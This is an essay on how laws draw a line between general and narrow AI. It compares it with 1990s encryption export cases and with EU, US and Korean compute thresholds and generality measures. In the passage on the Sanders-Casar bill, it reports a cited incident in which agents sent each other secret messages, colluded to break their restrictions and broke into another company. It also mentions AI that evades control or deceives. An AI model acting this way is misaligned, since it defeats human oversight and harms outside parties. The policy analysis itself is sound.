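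Karn argued that the algorithms on his disk were either widely available abroad or so weak that the NSA could break them. If so, blocking the disk's export achieved nothing. The judge treated this as a disagreement about foreign policy and declined to "delve" into it. After control over encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, Karn applied for a licence there, and the department refused it. The court later ordered a hearing on whether the disk was materially more useful than the book for producing a working encryption system.

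Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he needed licences for the programs but not for a textbook chapter containing encryption code. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, calling source code "inherently functional", and Nelson quoted that decision at length in his *Bernstein* dissent. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed the district judge's ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

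The Sixth Circuit did not rule that the export controls were unlawful. It indicated that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it, and that national security might outweigh free speech. But the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rules would directly reduce them. The court sent the case back to the district judge to consider the January 2000 rules.

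| Decision | Did the court treat source code as protected speech? | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn*, district court, 1996 | Did not decide | *O'Brien*, with deference on foreign policy | Government won |
| *Junger*, district court, 1998 | No, not expressive enough | *O'Brien* | Government won, then lost on appeal |
| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit, 1999 | Yes, as cryptographers use it | Prior restraint: discretion, deadlines and court review | Bernstein won, but the court withdrew the opinion |
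| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Yes | Probably intermediate, with proof of real harm | Sent back to the district court |

The choice of test largely decided who won. Under *O'Brien*, a judge asks whether a control serves an important purpose, and judges are reluctant to contradict the government about national security. Under the prior-restraint test, a judge looks at how officials grant licences, and a good purpose does not excuse a system without deadlines or court review. The Sixth Circuit took a position between the two, letting the government restrict code for security reasons but requiring evidence. Its decision still stands, but it binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

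### Did the lawsuits change the rules?

The panel's opinion was still in force when Gore announced the new encryption policy in mid-September 1999. The government risked losing its encryption rules in the circuit that includes Silicon Valley, which gave it a clear reason to change them before a final ruling. The January 2000 rule let people publish source code online without a prior licence, which removed Bernstein's main complaint.

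But the government could have met the court's objections by exempting published source code, or by adding firm criteria, deadlines and court review, while keeping strict limits on commercial products. Instead, it let companies sell encryption of any key length to most private buyers, which the ruling had not required. The lobbying of Congress explains that wider change better than the ruling does. The ruling is also not the only explanation for the treatment of source code, because the Commerce Department made it more generous after critics objected to its draft.

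The litigation therefore probably helped free published source code from export controls and added to the pressure to relax those controls more broadly, but it does not explain why the government dropped key length as its main test. No public record shows how heavily officials weighed the risk of losing in court.

### No ruling on key length

None of these courts held that a key-length limit was unlawful. The State Department did not give key length as its reason for putting Snuffle on the munitions list. Patel mentioned the 56-bit limit in 1997 only while describing the rules, and the Ninth Circuit panel did not discuss key length. Karn came closest to challenging a limit based on strength when he argued that some of his algorithms were too weak to matter, and the judge refused to consider whether he was right.

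A numerical limit may be easier to defend against the objection that succeeded in *Bernstein*, because applying a number leaves officials less discretion than deciding what serves the national interest. In the 1990s, however, the number mostly determined who needed permission. Officials then decided whether to grant it under the vague standard that Fletcher found unconstitutional.

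## Which laws and proposals already draw a line at generality?

Under the export rules that Bernstein challenged, numerical limits determined who needed permission, and officials then judged whether to grant it. The EU AI Act, the main law in force that singles out general AI, also combines numbers with judgement. It describes general-purpose AI models in words, and the European Commission, which enforces that part of the Act, uses training compute to decide which models probably fit the description. California and South Korea set much higher compute thresholds, aimed at the largest models. In the United States, some campaigners and members of Congress want to ban or cap systems that are both very general and very capable.

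| Law or proposal | Where the line falls | Role of breadth | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "Significant generality", indicated by 10^23 FLOP and the type of output | It is the legal test | Documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Capabilities of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Only general-purpose models can qualify | Testing, incident reports, security |
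| California's SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 FLOP | Part of the definition of a foundation model | Safety and reporting duties |
| S. 2938 (proposed) | 10^26 FLOP | None in the trigger | Federal testing as a condition of deployment |
| Aguirre's plan (proposed) | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | One of three properties | Strict liability, with a ban above 10^27 FLOP |
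| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Better than people in most domains, or able to disempower humanity | Part of one of two definitions | Permanent ban, and a pause for systems at 10^25 FLOP or more |

### The EU's words and the Commission's number

Article 3(63) of the AI Act covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many other products. The definition applies however the company sells the model, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

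A developer cannot check a model for "significant generality" the way a vendor could check a product's key length. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that the Act gives developers no specific criteria for assessing their models, and that listing every qualifying task would not be feasible. The Commission wanted a simple test, so it adopted one with two parts. A model should count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), images from text, or video from text.

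The compute figure comes from the Act's preamble, which treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on a large amount of data. Compute combines the two quantities, since a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with a billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality, but thinks it is the most suitable one at present because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

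The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Its list of example models included several below 10^23, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained those purely for research. The Commission decided that they were not representative of the models the Act should cover, and raised the threshold tenfold. That is a sensible reason for reducing universities' paperwork, but it is unrelated to how many tasks a model can do.

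The second part of the test comes closer to measuring breadth. The Commission reasons that a model that generates language can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings as wide a range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but includes those that work from text because their output can be so varied.

### When the number is wrong

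A model that meets both parts of the test is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. One that fails the test may still qualify if it can do many. The Commission illustrates this with models trained on 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

A model that only transcribes speech meets the test, because it generates text and is well over the compute figure, but it falls outside the law because transcription is all it does well. A model that only plays chess also exceeds the compute figure, but it fails the test because it generates no language, images or video, and it is also too narrow to be covered. A music generator that sings lyrics formally meets the test, because singing is a kind of speech, but the Commission excludes it because, like the transcriber, it does only one thing well.

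These cases are easy because the Commission stipulates what each model can do, but real products are harder to classify. OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-recognition model, can also translate speech into English and identify the speaker's language. Few people would call that a wide range of tasks, but the guidelines do not specify how many tasks would be enough or how different they would have to be. AlphaFold 3, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as general-purpose, produces molecular structures rather than language, so it fails the Commission's test. The Act would still cover it if it showed significant generality, and a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether it does.

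Under the 40-bit limit, a product with a 41-bit key did not qualify for the quick route, however harmless it was. The Commission's approach, by contrast, lets officials correct cases where the numerical threshold gives the wrong result, but it leaves developers with somewhat less certainty. The guidelines are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

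That uncertainty is tolerable while the duties are light. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model must document it for regulators and companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of truly free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Wrongly classifying a general model as narrow became riskier on 2 August 2026, when the Commission was due to begin enforcing the duties with fines.

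### Who answers for a modified model?

The European Commission wants anyone who further trains another developer's model to become responsible for the result only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as the proxy, so an outside company normally takes on a developer's duties if it modifies the model with more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

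If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that adapts it to legal work with 10^22 FLOP takes on no new duties, but one that retrains it with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP does. For a model outside the systemic-risk tier, the second company has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model was in that tier, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the company must test and secure it accordingly.

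The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would have been stricter for changes to large models than for equivalent changes to small ones. But developers often keep their training compute secret, so the Commission added a fallback for companies that don't know the original figure and can't estimate it. Their threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows the figure can use about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP before it takes on any duties, while a company that does not know it can use only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

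Few modifications cross the line at present, as the Commission says. The rule therefore protects the many small firms that adapt existing models, which is one of its purposes. Its weakness is that it relies on compute, when a small amount of well-chosen training can change a model's behavior more than a large amount of routine training.

### Higher thresholds

The EU's systemic-risk tier begins at a threshold a hundred times higher, 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training has finished. It can try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as test results, but not by pointing to its safety measures, because the Commission treats those as ways to manage the risk, not as proof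 that there is none. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The figure measures scale, so a chess program trained on that much compute would stay outside the tier only because the tier is limited to models that already count as general-purpose.

California's SB 53 has a similar structure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's frontier models as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its main duties concern catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10^26 threshold, and Illinois has passed a similar law. South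 Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold for safety duties at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure.

At 10^26 FLOP, a law's wording about generality probably makes little practical difference. Training at that scale is so expensive that companies have done it almost entirely for general models, so a law that ignored breadth would cover nearly the same systems. The wording matters far more around 10^23 FLOP, where a company might train a transcription model, a weather model or a general chatbot.

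Most other governments have not tried to write a binding definition. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the EU and other jurisdictions that host no developer above California's line. This group includes France and Canada because outside estimates put Mistral's and Cohere's models below the line. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in their survey were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Definitions appeared mainly in guidance and strategy documents, where vague wording does little harm. The survey is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, and some of these governments were still drafting laws.

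Many of the rules in the survey don't need a definition. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern what a person does with a system as what the system can do. Schwab and colleagues think this delays enforcement until harm occurs. They also report the opposing view of Anton Leicht, who argues that countries without leading AI developers can realistically govern only how people deploy models. He adds that delays and political pressure have set back the EU's attempt to regulate the models themselves. The survey found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models, so other jurisdictions have little experience enforcing a line at generality.

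### Three properties at once

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, proposed a stricter kind of line in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He considers generality alongside two other properties, autonomy (the ability to pursue goals without close supervision) and intelligence (competence at difficult tasks). He is most worried about systems that are strong in all three, because they could replace people and escape their control. A system that lacks one is more likely to remain a tool.

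On this view a protein-structure model can be highly intelligent and still be acceptable, because it is narrow and does not act on its own. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits is general and perhaps intelligent, but has little autonomy. Aguirre would regulate systems more heavily as they combine more of these properties, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems strong in all three, so a victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

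He would also cap compute at 10^27 FLOP for training a system and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one, regardless of how the system rates on the three properties. A developer training at the full permitted speed would reach the training cap in about 116 days. The caps would need far less judgement to enforce, since officials can count chips and estimate how much they have computed, while autonomy and intelligence are matters of degree.

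Requiring all three properties spares many useful systems that a test of generality alone would catch. But it makes evasion easier, because autonomy is often the simplest of the three to add later. A company could sell a general and intelligent model that only answers questions, and a customer could connect it to software that lets it make plans, use other programs and check its own work. American officials dealt with the same problem in encryption sockets by treating them as if they already contained encryption. A regulator who took that approach to autonomy would treat most capable chatbots as having all three properties.

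The caps have the opposite fault, because they apply regardless of a model's breadth. Unless governments made an exception, they would stop a very large model of the climate or of human cells just as they would a general one.

### S. 2938

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. As Congress Docket summarises it, developers would have to give the government detailed information about a system's training and design, and could not deploy the system without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, in which testers would attack the systems with methods as sophisticated as those used to defeat safeguards in practice.

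The bill defines superintelligence, but mainly so that the testers know what to look for. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* paraphrases the definition as AI that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. As under Aguirre's test, a system would have to combine these abilities, so a chess program could not qualify however well it played.

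According to Congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress judge whether the systems could become superintelligent or escape human control. It would also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The energy secretary would send Congress a detailed recommendation within 360 days of enactment.

The case for this approach is that it lets lawmakers gather evidence before they commit to a definition. If the description of superintelligence turns out to be poor, the testers will have looked for the wrong thing, but no one will have been imprisoned under it. The compute trigger is cruder, because it would require superintelligence tests for a weather model above 10^26 operations but not for a more worrying system just below that line. The requirement to cooperate could also delay products if the department were slow, much as case-by-case review delayed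 encryption exports in the 1990s.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, have proposed an outright ban. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Individuals who violated it could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

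*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defines superintelligence in either of two ways. The first is any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at least equal to those of people across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second is a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

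The first definition set a low bar for a permanent ban. A system needed only to match human performance on a broad range of tasks, which might be far fewer than most tasks. It was also unclear from the summary whether the system had to match an average person or an expert. A prosecutor could plausibly have argued that the best models of 2026 already met the definition.

The threshold seems to have risen by the time the sponsors introduced the bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first definition in the bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. That would exclude a system that only matches people, or one that beats them in a large minority of tasks.

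The words about easy modification, which Stan's description leaves out, were probably meant to stop developers from avoiding coverage by disabling a few abilities before release and letting customers restore them. The EU's one-third rule gives duties to whoever makes a large modification, whereas the Sanders-Casar wording would have made the original developer criminally liable for a small change that somebody else might make. That liability would have depended heavily on the meaning of "easily". It could mean an afternoon's work for a hobbyist or a month's for a specialist team, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid.

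The second definition does not mention breadth, although a system able to disempower humanity would presumably need a wide range of skills. That ability is also very hard to test for, since nobody could safely let a system demonstrate it. The definition's example is oddly mild, because a program that spreads effective disinformation might undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

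Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the new regulator to watch for, so accounts differ on how strict this part of the bill is. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. This objection is strong if the traits trigger a ban, but much weaker if they trigger only closer monitoring. Deception is a particularly poor guide to generality, because even a program that only plays poker deceives people when it bluffs.

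Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The EU uses almost the same figure, but only to decide which developers must notify it and test their models.

The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of their systems. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged secret messages and worked together to break their restrictions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, to find answers for an assignment. The sponsors add that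 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to halt or delay work that got ahead of their safeguards, and had taken no meaningful steps to keep those promises. This is good evidence that voluntary commitments are weak. But the agents were dangerous because they acted together without supervision, so the incident supports a test of autonomy or controllability at least as well as one of generality.

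Some employees of AI companies support the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their reasons are for stopping superintelligence, and would equally support a bill that defined it better. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban, saying the problem needed a more measured approach. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Republican-controlled Congress.

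Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, objected to the idea of a ban. In a statement from ITIF (2026), he said that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. How far the two disagree depends partly on whether narrow systems could deliver those breakthroughs and whether the bill would exempt such systems. The sponsors' summary contains no such exemption. Without one, the pause would cover a model trained with 10^25 operations even if it only designed medicines.

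Congress could borrow wording for an exemption from a Senate bill, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, that defines artificial general intelligence as "distinct from narrow artificial intelligence systems designed for specific tasks in defined domains". The definition appears in a section that requires a government report and expires at the end of 2027, so its wording has few consequences there. If a criminal law used the same wording, developers would have a strong reason to describe their systems as narrow, and a court applying the words "designed for" would look at what the developer intended rather than what the system can do.

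## Can generality be measured the way key length can?

Key length gave officials in the 1990s a single whole number. A programmer fixed it when designing the product, every copy had the same one, and the State Department could confirm it with a test key. Any two officials examining the product would get the same answer. A law that treats general AI differently from narrow AI would be much easier to enforce if generality had a number like that. Researchers have proposed several measures, and experts working for the European Commission developed one of the most detailed in 2025. All of them depend on choices that nobody has to make when counting bits.

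### Key length was also a proxy

A long key protects data only if the cipher has no flaw that lets an attacker skip most of the search. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK, a proposed method of signing data designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Recovering a key from a small version of it should have taken about 2^64 steps, but the new attack needed about 2^38, some 67 million times fewer. The attack did not change the key length, but the designers would have to double it to regain the security they had claimed. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing.

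HAWK was a candidate, so nobody depended on it. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

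An official who checked an affected product's key length in November would have found the correct number but overestimated the product's security. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported the NSA's 2 December advice to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption. He concluded that readiness now depends more on how easily an organisation can replace an algorithm than on its confidence in any one algorithm.

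A cryptographer can at least demonstrate a flaw of this kind. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that an attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Subtler results take longer to verify. Anthropic also found a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, and two of its researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. But cryptographers agree on what breaking a cipher means, while there is no such agreement about what makes a system general, so anyone testing for generality first has to define it.

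### The Joint Research Centre's measure

The European Commission uses training compute as a proxy for generality, but its science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how one might test for generality directly. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method meant to be easy to apply, hard to manipulate and usable for about two years. The proposal is the experts' own and does not bind the Commission.

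They began with a standard theory of human intelligence, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides it into broad and narrow abilities. Other researchers had already derived from it a list of 14 abilities relevant to AI. Burden and colleagues kept four:

- attention and search, which means picking out relevant information;
- comprehension and expression, which covers understanding and producing language or other meaningful material;
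- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They dropped abilities such as navigation, social interaction and physical movement, and conceded that other people might reasonably choose a different four.

An evaluator would first exclude any model that cannot take instructions for varied tasks, such as a chess program. The remaining models answer ADeLe, a set of 16,108 questions that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues assembled from 20 existing benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, for *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. For example, in one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to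 a box while Sally is away, and the reader has to predict where Sally will look. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. Zhou and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.86 between GPT-4o's ratings and those that five people had agreed on, where 1 would be perfect.

To score a model's reasoning, the evaluator takes all the questions that demand level 3 reasoning, discards any that demand more than level 3 of anything else, and works out what percentage the model answers correctly. The evaluator then does the same at the other levels and fits a curve to the results. The model's score is the level at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. A model that correctly answers 80 per cent of the questions at level 3, 50 per cent at level 4 and 20 per cent at level 5 would score 4.

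This score has an advantage over an ordinary average, which depends on how hard the test is. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, on questions that mainly test knowledge of natural science. The model answered 62 per cent of them correctly and scored 4.3. If an examiner repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the model's average would drop below 40 per cent, but its score would still be 4.3.

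The levels would mean more if they corresponded to what people can do. Burden and colleagues suggest tying level 3, for example, to questions that about one person in 1,000 can answer. Level 5 would then correspond to one person in 100,000. Testing enough people to calibrate that level directly would be impractical, so evaluators would have to extrapolate from easier questions. They would also have to decide whom to test, since science graduates and the general public would produce different scales. The scores Burden and colleagues published use the original, uncalibrated levels.

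### Where should the cut-off be?

A law needs a yes or no, so the evaluator has to combine the scores. One way is to average them, and the kind of average determines how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A model that scores 5, 5, 5 and 2 has an arithmetic mean of 4.25, a geometric mean of 3.98 and a harmonic mean, which penalises low scores most, of 3.64. With a cut-off of 4.0, the model would count as general by the arithmetic mean and narrow by the other two.

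The choice of average made little difference. Burden and colleagues examined 15 language models, most of which were about equally good at everything, and the three averages usually differed by less than 0.1. The cut-off mattered much more, as the results below for ten of the models show.

| Model | Mean score | General at 3.5? | General at 4.0? | General at 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
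| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 3.63 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 2.63 | No | No | No |
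| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |

Of all 15 models, eight qualify at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only one at 4.5.

At 4.0, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by distillation passes, while Llama 3.1 405B fails despite having about 29 times as many parameters. The choice of abilities probably explains much of this. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends largely on its size, whereas models that work through problems step by step, as the DeepSeek model does, are better at reasoning and abstraction. Burden and colleagues included reasoning and abstraction among the four abilities they kept, but not knowledge. If they had included knowledge of law, medicine and history, the larger model might well have scored higher than the smaller one. People can reasonably disagree about whether better reasoning or broader knowledge makes a model more general, so more precise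 testing would not settle the question.

GPT-4o also falls short of the 4.0 cut-off, scoring 3.90 on the most lenient of the three averages. Yet Burden and colleagues, who do not prescribe a cut-off, remark that 4.0 appears to capture the models people intuitively consider general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as their example. The gap is only 0.1, and they list the scores without margins of error, so it may mean nothing. This inconsistency is minor in a research report, but in a law it would decide whether the developer of one of the world's best-known models had to comply. Their remark also suggests that they were using intuition to check the measure, since they judged the cut-off by whether familiar models ended up on the expected side.

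The evaluator could instead require a model to reach the cut-off in a set number of abilities. Requiring all of them is strict, because even the best models have occasional weak spots. Burden and colleagues found that under this rule, the number of qualifying models shrinks quickly as the cut-off rises. They mention requiring three of the four abilities as an option. Several models had scores so close together that changing the required number by one could change their status. Burden and colleagues left the final rule and cut-off to the authorities.

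Officials chose the 40-bit limit rather arbitrarily too, but nobody needed to argue about how many bits a product used. A generality score depends on which abilities are included and how they are averaged, so a developer who disliked the result could challenge both the limit and the score.

### What counts as one task?

Burden and colleagues measure abilities because counting tasks directly is even harder. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a social media platform that uses a language model to translate messages. The model's use could be described as "social media", "translation" or predicting the next word. The first description makes the model look very general, but by that standard ordinary encryption is even more general, because so many kinds of software use it. The last description makes the model look very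 narrow.

They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, for instance by listing the functions it offers to other programs. By this measure, a company that used an enormous model only to recommend videos would be running a specialised system, whatever else the model could do. This has some appeal for a regulator, who could read the list of functions, and for a company, which could stay below the threshold by offering fewer functions. But it would not help much if someone stole or published the weights, since the restrictions are usually in the software around the model.

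It also runs into the original problem, because someone still has to decide how many tasks a single function contains. A chatbot may offer just one function, which accepts text and returns text, and so may a translation service. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that some functions are more general than others and that their definition is not fully rigorous.

In a leaked document, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated a system as general if it earned hundreds of billions of dollars. Revenue is easy to measure, but this test would make Google's advertising software more general than a language model.

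Papers from 2026 have not settled the definition of generality. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions into four families, based on the number of tasks, the ability to transfer learning to new tasks, a list of capabilities, or a single underlying mechanism. It finds none satisfactory on its own. A list of tasks never ends, and a large enough bundle of narrow programs could appear to satisfy it. This last objection may matter less to a regulator than to a theorist, because a bundle that could do everything a general model does would raise many of the same concerns.

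*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects comparisons with people, arguing that human cognition is not general either. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This avoids listing every task and would detect a model that seems narrow but that a customer could quickly retrain. However, the evaluator would need a supply of tasks that are new to the system and would have to decide how much extra training and data to allow.

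Even researchers who start from the same theory of intelligence can get very different results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, which Burden and colleagues left out. In its formula, generality *G* runs from 0 to 1:

*G* = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

A language model with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to sense or move would get 0.5. A robot with 0.4 for cognition and 0.8 for movement would get 0.6. A law that used this formula might classify a warehouse robot as general and the best chatbot as narrow, which is the reverse of what most lawmakers want.

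Lawmakers could also replace the single line with a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who objected to treating generality as a choice between narrow and general. At level 3 a system succeeds in several domains that need different kinds of thinking, at level 4 in most human cognitive domains, and at level 5 in all of them. If each higher level carried heavier duties, misjudging a system by one level would harm its developer less than misjudging whether to ban it. But an evaluator cannot tell whether a system succeeds in most domains without a complete list of them.

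### Comparing systems with people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, gives a high score a clearer meaning by comparing AI systems with people on the same tests. It covers ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, planning, social understanding and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. An evaluator would compare the system with a representative sample of adults who had at least completed secondary school, and report the percentage it outperforms on each faculty without combining the ten results.

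A legislator could more easily defend "better than half of adults at all ten" than "4.0 on the ADeLe scale", since voters and judges would understand it. The test would also be demanding, because a system that outperformed nearly everyone on nine faculties but fell below the median adult on the tenth would not qualify, although it might be useful, or dangerous, in many jobs. Burnell and colleagues designed the framework to track progress towards human-level AI, not as a legal threshold.

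Some of the necessary tests do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also found that many good benchmarks in other areas are fully public, so models may have seen the answers. They did not consider existing benchmarks sufficient to assess AI cognition reliably. They also warn that a system can give very different results when it repeats the same complex task, so a score needs a margin of error.

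If abilities rise together, evaluators might not need to test every one. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, takes this approach to the EU's higher tier for the most advanced models. It combines benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one score and uses GPT-4o as the reference model. It cites earlier research in which three underlying factors explained 97 per cent of the variation in models' results.

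This is good evidence that one can rank language models with fairly few tests. It is weaker evidence that one can draw a line between narrow and general AI, because the disputed cases are often not language models. A protein model, for example, may be excellent at chemistry but unable to read a sentence. Hobbhahn and colleagues also acknowledge that the factors can shift as researchers add new models and benchmarks, so a model's classification could change even if the model did not.

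### Tools and later changes

A key's length doesn't depend on the software that uses it, but a model's abilities depend heavily on the tools it has. A model with web search can answer questions about facts it never learned, and one with a calculator can do sums it would otherwise get wrong. Burden and colleagues would specify in advance which tools a model may use during testing, and give every model the same ones.

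Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a model tested alone may perform quite differently from the product. They admit that this is awkward because it makes the model's apparent intelligence depend on the software built around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a question tests. For example, a history question no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the web.

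Testing a model without tools understates what customers can do with it, and testing it with the developer's own tools misses any that others add later, so neither method suits a law about models particularly well. A regulator could test with the best publicly available tools, but would have to repeat the test as those tools improved.

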